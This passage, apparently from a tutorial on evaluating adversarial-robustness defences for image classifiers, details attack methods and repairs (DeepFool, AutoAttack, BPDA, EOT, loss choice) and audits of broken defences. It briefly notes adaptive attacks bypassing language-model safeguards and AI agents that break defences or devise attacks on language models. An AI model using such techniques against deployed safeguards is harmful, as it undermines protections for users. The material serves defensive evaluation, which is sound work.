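PGD with normalised steps takes only a direction from the gradient. DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), also uses the gradient's length. It treats the margin m as linear around the current image and moves straight to the point where this linear approximation reaches zero. Under ℓ2, the step and its length are

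$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}$$

With more than two classes, the attack estimates the distance to each rival class and moves towards the nearest. It repeats this from each new point until the prediction changes.

For the three-pixel classifier without the rounding, the margin is 0.25 and the gradient's length is about 2.29, so DeepFool reaches the boundary in a single step of 0.109. Without a norm bound, PGD with ℓ2 steps of 0.04 would first succeed at a distance of 0.12. DeepFool therefore comes closer to the smallest perturbation, and it needs neither a step size nor a norm bound.

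DeepFool works well only if the margin is close to linear all the way to the boundary. If the slope at the image is a tenth of the average slope between the image and the boundary, DeepFool's first step is ten times too long. A normalised PGD step would keep its usual length.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a later attack of this kind, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB). On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, FAB reduced accuracy to 44.8% and the best version of PGD reduced it to 44.3%, so the linear approximation weakened the attack only slightly. On a few other models, FAB was the strongest attack they tried. But on a network whose activation function had deliberate jumps, FAB found no adversarial examples, and accuracy stayed at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered images. An attack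 that did not use gradients reduced it to 20.4%.

FAB is also a poor choice for defences with random outputs. It returns images on or very near the decision boundary, so a small random variation in the classifier can make it label them correctly again. PGD can continue past the boundary to a point where the wrong class outscores the correct one by a larger margin.

Black-box attacks need only the model's outputs, so a missing or misleading gradient cannot stop them, but they require many queries. Backpropagation gives all 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image in one backward pass. An attacker who estimated each derivative by changing one value at a time would need 3,073 queries for a single step and over 300,000 for a hundred steps.

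Square Attack uses random search, which avoids the need to estimate a gradient. It makes random changes within the norm bound and keeps those that improve its objective. Croce and Hein ran it with 5,000 queries per image. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it left 53.1% accuracy, almost nine percentage points more than the best version of PGD. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks. On the MNIST network whose first layer had turned into threshold filters, it left 88.6% accuracy, while PGD left 90.6%.

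Since each kind of attack fails on different models, Croce and Hein combined four of them into a package called AutoAttack. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that compares the logits directly. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model resists all four attacks on it:

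$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ returns. Taking the worst result for each image gives a lower accuracy than the best single attack whenever the attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 model, for example, the best single attack left 31.2% accuracy and the four attacks together left 29.4%.

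The last column of the table shows each attack's worst failure across 49 models, which is the largest gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under whichever of the four attacks lowered it most.

| Attack in AutoAttack | What it uses | Effort per image | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | gradient | 100 steps | 89 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | gradient | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | under 12 |
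| FAB, targeted | gradient and linearised boundary | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | 59 |
| Square Attack | class scores | 5,000 queries | 70 |

The two versions of APGD share an update rule, but their worst failures differ greatly. On one model, the cross-entropy version left 89.5% accuracy and the DLR version left none. Some of the DLR version's advantage may come from targeting nine different wrong classes, since the cross-entropy version makes only one untargeted run. In either case, changing the objective mattered more on that model than switching to an entirely different kind of attack, because FAB also reduced its accuracy to zero.

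### How often published defences have failed

Three large studies tested published defences again. They chose their samples differently and did not all count the same thing as a failure.

| Study | Sample | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 papers from one conference in 2018 | adapted to each defence | 6 broken completely, 1 partly, 2 claims left standing |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences from three conferences | adapted to each defence | all 13 circumvented |
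| Croce and Hein | 49 models without random outputs | AutoAttack with fixed settings | accuracy below the published figure for 48, by more than 10 points for 13 |
| Croce and Hein | 9 tests of models with random outputs | AutoAttack with changes for randomness | accuracy below the published figure in all 9, by more than 10 points in 7 |

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy, and one partially, leaving 55%. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers had not presented it as a defence. The two papers whose claims held up both used forms of adversarial training, and one of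 them was by Mądry and colleagues.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. They concluded that the tools were good enough and that the problem lay in how researchers carried out their tests. Every development team that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

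The thirteen-out-of-thirteen result does not estimate how often defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that each illustrated a different idea and left out any that they expected to fail in the same way as one they already had. They did report every defence they initially selected, so they did not drop any that held up. They counted a defence as circumvented if the attack reduced accuracy substantially below the published figure, even if not to zero. Most of the defences ended up no more robust than a baseline model.

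Croce and Hein's sample is the largest, with over 50 models from 35 papers. Most of the reductions in robust accuracy were modest. For example, the published figure for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. But for eight of the 49 models without random outputs, the reduction exceeded 30 percentage points. AutoAttack failed to lower only one published figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. It came within 0.03 percentage points of that figure with much less computation.

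Some of the small differences may mean little, because some papers reported results on only part of the test set. Several research teams did not reply or could not supply their models, and their defences might have done better or worse than those tested. More importantly, AutoAttack used the same settings on all 49 models. The 13 large reductions therefore show that the original tests were weaker than a good fixed attack, but not how many of the other 36 models would withstand an attack designed for them.

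The same concern now applies to language models. Nasr and colleagues report that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions.

### Can the adaptation be automated?

Adapting an attack takes time and skill, and doing it badly makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein noted that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had failed to test their defences properly. They designed AutoAttack to work without any tuning, so that its result does not depend on who runs it. They describe it as the minimum test for a new defence and explicitly do not claim that it is the best possible attack.

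Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. For each of the thirteen defences they studied, they read the paper and the code, formed a hypothesis about why the original test might have missed adversarial examples, tried an attack, and revised the hypothesis. They then grouped what had worked into six themes, such as targeting the part of the defence on which the rest depends. The most common theme, attacking the full defence or something close to it, applied to seven of the thirteen.

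These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a fixed test can catch many weak defences and still miss others. One of Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defences was the network with the jumping activation function. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.5% without being adapted to it. But Croce and Hein had to recognise which defences had random outputs and decide how to modify AutoAttack for them. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, left out FAB and changed how Square Attack accepts an update.

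*AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new diffusion purification defence, cites several studies in which AutoAttack, run with fixed settings, overestimated the robustness of such defences because it relied on misleading gradients. The paper instead tested its own defence with 200 steps of PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. The defence's developers chose this attack themselves, so an independent evaluator might find a stronger one.

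Once everyone uses a fixed test, developers may also tune their defences to it. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers using AutoAttack. They restrict which models may enter, to exclude defences that merely make gradient attacks ineffective. To discourage tuning to AutoAttack, they also invite adaptive attacks from outside, especially where AutoAttack flags that its accuracy estimate may be too high. They aim to list the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, whichever attack produced it. In early 2026, the project's public code had gone eleven months without an update. The leaderboard can still be useful, but an old entry shows only that nobody has submitted a stronger attack, which is weak evidence of robustness if few people are trying.

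Testing with a wider range of attacks can reduce dependence on any one package. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and found that only a few outperformed the rest. They recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao and colleagues (2021) had a program search over combinations of attack components for each defence. The program can only choose among the components it is given, so it can't devise a new one, such as a loss that depends on a peculiarity of one defence's code.

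AI agents might be able to adapt the attack to each defence, because they can read the defence's code and write new attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They narrowed more than 600,000 research papers to 211 that proposed varied defences and had public code. They could get the code from only 46 to run, which yielded 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a norm bound and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the bound. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

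The later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the higher scores. The ensemble in the table combines several agents.

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Defences broken in original research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models performed almost equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in the original research code as the other did. A test on only tidy code would have hidden most of this difference. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

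The first version of the benchmark also recorded where agents got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that version on research code, the agent got 31 of the 51 implementations running, made 22 of them differentiable, took one FGSM step against 13 and extended this to PGD for 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it got the defence running. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

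Those are software problems, and better coding models may well overcome them. Other failures were closer to the skill that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case, the agent made up a gradient for an operation that had no derivative, and that gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. When PGD followed a misleading gradient, the agent never found the right fix.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark does not prove that the defence is broken at its best settings, because they may have run a simplified or poorly tuned version. Some of the defences also had published attacks that a model might have seen in training. This probably did not raise the early scores by much, since giving the agent the earlier attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

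In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but the agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

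## Diagnosing a failed attack and repairing its gradient

When plain PGD leaves a model's accuracy high, the attack's behaviour often shows whether the search has broken down, so an evaluator should examine it before designing a new attack.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence's design can mask its gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients differ from one computation to the next because the defence makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or extremely large during backpropagation through a very deep computation, such as running a network many times in a loop.

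### Checks to run when PGD fails

The evaluator can obtain a loss curve with almost no extra work by recording the loss at every step, along with the prediction, for a few dozen images. When an attack works, the loss climbs quickly and then levels off. If the loss stays at its starting value, the gradients may be zero, or the model may be so confident that cross-entropy has almost no slope. Erratic jumps suggest noisy gradients, or steps so long that the attack keeps overshooting. If the loss is still climbing at the last step, the attack stopped too early.

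If computing the gradient twice at the same image gives different results, the computation involves randomness. If the gradient changes abruptly between that image and a point a tiny distance away, the loss is jagged.

| Symptom | What it suggests | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays flat | zero gradients or a saturated loss | that the image has no adversarial example |
| Gradients are zero, infinite or undefined | an operation with no useful derivative, or unstable arithmetic | that the model will fail once the gradient is repaired |
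| Gradients change between runs or between nearby points | random choices or a jagged loss | that averaging will be enough to fix the attack |
| Accuracy stays above zero at a very large ε | a broken attack | how low accuracy would fall at the usual bound |
| Many more steps lower accuracy | an attack that had not converged | that the longer attack has converged |
| A black-box or one-step attack beats PGD | misleading gradients, or a search stuck at a poor maximum | that the better attack is close to the best one |

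The clearest check is to run the attack at a very large ε. With an ℓ∞ bound of 1 on the 0–1 pixel scale, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, including one from another class. Adversarial examples then certainly exist, so if accuracy stays above zero, the attack is at fault. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the attack works, because an attack that succeeds at ε = 1 can still miss adversarial examples at ε = 8/255.

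A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, and random sampling should do worse than either. If PGD finds no adversarial example, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the bound and treating any success as a warning. PGD fails this check on the three-pixel classifier with rounded inputs. It never moves from the original image, yet 3 in 64 random points within the bound of 0.10 fool the defence, so a hundred random points would expose the problem more than 99% of the time. On an image with 3,072 values, random points are much less likely to succeed, so their failure is little evidence that PGD is working.

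Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not cover every case of masking. It is also easy to read too much into the shape of a curve. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three versions of one small network. Each version was attacked on 3,000 correctly classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One version was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially at ℓ∞ bounds of 0.1 and 0.2.

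Under attack at a bound of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. At a bound of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness, and that the number of steps before the first error separates the models better. The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison supports it only weakly, because the networks were also similarly robust at the 0.1 bound, with accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%.

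The study's comparison of successive gradients is more useful. At the first step, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was more robust and had no obvious mechanism for masking gradients, so unsteady gradients alone do not show that a defence masks gradients. The study has a single author and did not check its robust accuracies with AutoAttack. It used one dataset and a network with two convolutional layers, so its results may not carry over to larger models.

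### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into automatic tests, each with a suggested repair.

| Failure | How the program detects it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | the gradient has length zero, or computing it returns an error | substitute a usable derivative |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the image | average over random draws or nearby points |
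| Silent success | the final image fails, but an earlier one in the same run succeeded | keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still account for 1% or more of the total improvement | take more steps or change the step size |
| Transfer failure | the image fools the simplified model that the attacker used, but not the real defence | include every part of the defence |
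| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even without a norm bound | change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the program draws s = 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image. With $L_0$ for the loss at the image and $L_i$ for the loss at the i-th point, it computes

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|\Big\}$$

and raises the flag if V is at least 0.1. The test for incomplete optimisation uses the best loss found so far, so that random jumps do not confuse it. Suppose the best loss goes from 0.2 at the start to 2.1 ten steps before the end and 2.2 at the end. The last ten steps then contributed 0.1 of a total improvement of 2.0, or 5%, and the attack needs to run longer.

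The order of the checks saves computing time. The evaluator first tests a small random subset of the images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either would make a full attack pointless. After any repairs, the attack runs on all of them, and the program checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If it finds none of these but the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the norm bound and reruns the attack on a subset.

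Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of one defence that randomly transforms its inputs, this caused silent successes on 33% of the images.

They applied the method to seven defences. For each defence, the table gives the accuracy under the original attack, under the better of two untailored Auto-PGD runs (one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss), and under the repaired attack.

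| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to 0% only because the repaired attack took 100 steps instead of 10. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, also reduced it to 0%. On four of the seven defences, Auto-PGD came within two percentage points of the repaired attack, a difference of at most two images, since each defence was tested on only 100. The repairs mattered most for JPEG compression, k-Winners-Take-All and the random transformations, where the gradient was missing or unreliable.

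Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original tests other researchers had already shown to be wrong, so the results are better evidence that the indicators detect known faults than that they find new ones. No indicator fired on two evaluations that they considered sound, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network. But on six other published robust models, Auto-PGD run without a norm bound failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested, depending on the model. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255. When an indicator fires, it is a good reason to try another loss, but it does not show how far the accuracy would fall. Pintor and colleagues also point out that a clean result does not prove robustness.

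### Substituting a derivative for a rounding layer

Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences with a part that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass to get the prediction and the loss. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces that part with a similar function that has a usable derivative.

Suppose a defence applies a rounding layer q to the image before the classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

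$$\nabla_x L\big(f(q(x))\big) = J_q(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=q(x)}$$

where $J_q$ is the matrix of derivatives of the rounded values with respect to the original ones. Rounding produces a staircase, which is flat except at its jumps, so $J_q$ is zero almost everywhere and wipes out the rest of the gradient. But a rounded value is always close to the original, so the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is a good approximation to q. Its derivative is 1. BPDA therefore replaces $J_q$ with the identity matrix:

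$$\hat g = \nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=q(x)}$$

In code, the attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. The three-pixel classifier, with its margin of $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 1$, its bound of 0.10 and its steps of 0.04, goes through these stages:

| Step | Image that the attacker keeps | Image after rounding | Margin of the real defence |
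|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.86) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.82) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.8) | −0.10 |

After the first step, the defence still rounds the image back to the original, so the margin has not changed. An evaluator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the attack was not working. The attacker must store the unrounded image between steps. If the code overwrote it with the rounded one, 0.46 would return to 0.5 every time and the attack would make no progress.

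BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass and replaces it only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing the non-differentiable part on both passes, and found this either completely ineffective or many times less effective. A one-pixel classifier shows how replacing it on both passes can fail. Suppose the classifier picks the correct class whenever the pixel value is above 0.38, and the attack lowers the pixel from 0.44 to 0.36. Without rounding, the classifier is now wrong, so the attacker stops. But the real defence rounds 0.36 to 0.4 and is right. With BPDA, the attacker sees that the image has not succeeded and continues until the value drops below 0.35.

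The identity works for operations that leave the image nearly unchanged, such as denoising or mild compression. For other operations, the attacker needs a substitute that approximates the operation.

BPDA is less suited to gradients that vanish or explode in a long loop. Some defences run an optimisation loop that moves each image towards a set of typical images before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged. They then search over z, so the attacker does not have to send a gradient back through the loop.

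### The error-correcting-code defence and log(exp(y))

Sometimes a gradient disappears because of the order in which the code does its arithmetic. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied combined many classifiers, each trained on a different yes-or-no question about the image. Each class had a code word, a list of the correct outputs for that class, and the defence predicted the class whose code word was nearest to the classifiers' outputs. The developers hoped the redundancy would correct a few wrong outputs, as error-correcting codes do in telecommunications.

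The defence's own results contained a warning sign. It kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey, so accuracy should have fallen at least to the level of guessing. The defence's developers had cited the graph of these results as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy dropped steeply as the bound grew.

In the code, Tramèr and colleagues found that each classifier's output passed through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program then took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. They compare the effect to processing a number y with

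$$g(y) = \log(\exp(y))$$

Mathematically, log(exp(y)) equals y, and its derivative is 1. A computer, however, evaluates the two functions separately. When y is 100, exp(y) is too large to store in 32-bit arithmetic and becomes infinity. The chain rule then multiplies the derivative of the logarithm, which is 1 divided by infinity, by the derivative of the exponential, which is infinity. Zero times infinity is undefined, so the gradient is lost. The sigmoid causes a problem that is harder to notice. At an input of 20, its output rounds to exactly 1, where its computed derivative is zero.

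Tramèr and colleagues repaired the attack by removing the sigmoid and the logarithm and using a loss based directly on the scores. This brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20% at a bound of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and kept any image that succeeded at any step. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with a published 57%. Most of the drop came from removing the two functions and changing the loss.

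The underlying idea may still work, even though this version failed. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) report that redesigned versions were more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ensembles. They also note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to such attacks.

### Averaging over the defence's random choices

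A defence that resizes or adds noise to each image at random gives a different gradient every time. Following the gradient from a single draw leads to an image that fools the model under that draw, and the next draw may undo it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead follows the average. If r stands for the random choices, the attacker draws them n times at each step and computes

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x), y\big)$$

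The equality holds for smooth losses because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

The number of draws matters because PGD often uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose an entry is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, compared with 81% for the average of 20 draws and 98% for the average of 100.

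Averaging the gradient over n draws takes n times as much computation, because each draw needs its own forward and backward pass. A 100-step attack needs 2,000 passes per image with 20 draws per step, and 10,000 with 100 draws. The noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The evaluator can raise n on a small set of images until accuracy stops falling, then use that value for the full test.

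Randomness also makes successes harder to count. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that randomly misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by submitting the same image repeatedly. Unless the threat model allows repeated tries, the evaluator should classify each finished image several times with fresh random choices and report how often the attack succeeds. Running the same test on unaltered images helps show how many errors are unrelated to the attack.

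If a defence has both a random part and a part without a derivative, the attacker can combine the two repairs by computing a BPDA gradient for each random draw and averaging the results.

### k-Winners-Take-All and a jagged loss

A loss can be so jagged that its gradients are useless even though the defence makes no random choices and the computer calculates every derivative correctly. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) does this on purpose. It is the network with the jumping activation function that AutoAttack had reduced to 18.5% accuracy. In each layer, the defence keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

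$$\phi_k(\mathbf y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A layer with two outputs, 1.00 and 0.99, and k = 1 passes on the first and drops the second. If the next layer adds the first output and subtracts the second, its result is 1.00. When a tiny change to the image lowers the first output to 0.98, the second becomes the winner and the result jumps to −0.99, although the gradient predicted a fall of only 0.02. The gradient is calculated with the set of winners fixed, so it is correct only until that set changes. In a deep network with thousands of outputs, a very small change to the image is enough to change the set.

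Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction from an image. The margin alternated between roughly constant stretches and jumps, even though the image changed by at most 0.1% of the input range. The gradient at the attack's current input gives the slope of the nearly flat stretch around it, but the large changes in the margin all happen at the jumps between stretches.

The paper that proposed k-WTA reported robust accuracies of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training, for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Its attacks used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. The paper also tested adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, and called this the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can still differ greatly in their internals. The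 original tests did not include attacks that query the defended model itself.

Their own first attempt was plain PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They concluded that the attack needed a gradient that described a wider area. One way to define such a gradient is to blur the loss by averaging it over random shifts δ, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

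$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f(x+\delta), y)\big]$$

The blurred loss has no jumps, and PGD can climb it. The attacker can estimate its gradient from differences in the loss between pairs of opposite points:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) \approx \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(f(x+\delta_j),y) - L(f(x-\delta_j),y)\big]$$

This needs M evaluations of the model and no backpropagation. Averaging the ordinary gradients at the same M points can give a different answer when the loss has jumps. The rounding defence is an extreme case because its gradient is zero on every step of the staircase, so the average of any number of gradients is also zero. Differences can still recover the slope. Moving the first pixel of the three-pixel image up and down by 0.10 gives rounded values of 0.6 and 0.4 and margins of 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing the margin difference of 0.40 by the distance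 of 0.20 gives the correct slope of 2. Moving the pixel by only 0.04 would give zero, because both values round to 0.5. The shifts therefore have to be large enough to cross the jumps, though very large ones average out details that the attack needs.

Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as estimating gradients from finite differences, but their printed formula averages gradients at opposite points. Each estimate used M = 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the norm bound. After 100 steps, the attack had reduced the normally trained network's accuracy from the published 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%.

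The second result means that k-WTA made adversarial training less effective, since adversarial training alone gives this kind of network some real robustness. PGD probably failed during training too.

With 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, this attack evaluates the network two million times per image. Pintor and colleagues lowered accuracy to 9% with 2,000 samples per estimate, but their original accuracy was 67%, so they probably attacked a different version of the defence and the two results are not directly comparable. Their indicators still showed unfinished optimisation on some images, which suggests that more computation would have lowered accuracy further.

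### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), combines randomness with an unusual way of merging predictions. Its design was inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye. The classifier receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with random noise, shifts, and changes in contrast and colour. Separate linear classifiers then make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack on the final layer often fails to change the predictions from earlier ones.

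A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the predictors from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes a middling score for each class, such as the third highest, so that one badly fooled predictor cannot decide the outcome. The gradient of a third-highest score depends on which predictor ranks third, and this can change at any step of the attack.

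Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and without adversarial training. They used the version of AutoAttack for models with random outputs, which runs two attacks. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way. On CIFAR-100, they also list 37% accuracy after the second attack, well below the reported 48%. This may be because some images fooled the model during the attack but not when it classified them again with new random choices.

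"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" considered gradient masking very unlikely, partly because of experiments that removed or reordered the steps of CrossMax. It also reported that attacks on the model produced changes people could interpret, such as features of the target class, and proposed that models with this property tend to be robust.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, disagreed and reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to almost nothing. That first result was wrong. In December 2024, Fort tried to reproduce the attack and found that its perturbations were far larger than the bound allowed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the error to a loop around PGD. The inner attack kept its output within 8/255 of its starting image, but each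 new round started from the previous round's output, so the total perturbation could grow by up to 8/255 per round. It measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after all twenty.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected the attack. Within the proper bound, it reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

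Fort maintains that the defence is meaningfully robust. He says that Zhang and colleagues attacked a quick demonstration version, and he reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model under properly bounded attacks. The two sides attacked different models, so 14% and "more than 20%" can both be right. Neither figure supports the original 48%, and a stronger attack could lower Fort's preliminary figure. The corrected results also suggest that attacks can produce recognisable images on a model whose gradients are still a poor guide to its weaknesses.

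Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack. In a lecture, he showed two images that had fooled the model within the bound of 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label is no longer a fair standard. But two images and a restricted choice of answers cannot show how often this happens, and CIFAR images are so small that people may find some of them ambiguous even before the attack. In a proper test, people would label a random sample of the successful images, along with the originals, without knowing which were which.

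An evaluator could easily have caught the coding error by reloading the original images after the attack, measuring each returned image's distance from its original, and rejecting any image that exceeded the bound. This check has to come after the outermost loop, because in this case each PGD run had stayed within its limit.

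## Choosing a loss that fits the defence

A correct gradient is of little use if the loss is unsuitable. Tramèr and colleagues call the loss the key component of any adaptive attack, and it is often the part to change first. A new loss takes a few lines of code and usually adds no passes through the network. Changing the loss is also a quick way to check an earlier result. If accuracy then falls sharply, the earlier result overstated the model's robustness.

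### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small rise in the true class's logit changes the first term at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate of $p_y$. A small rise in any other logit $z_i$ changes only the second term, at a rate of $p_i$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

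The last step holds because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$. Each term in the final sum is a direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true one, weighted by the wrong class's probability. As $p_y$ approaches 1, every weight approaches zero, and so does the gradient.

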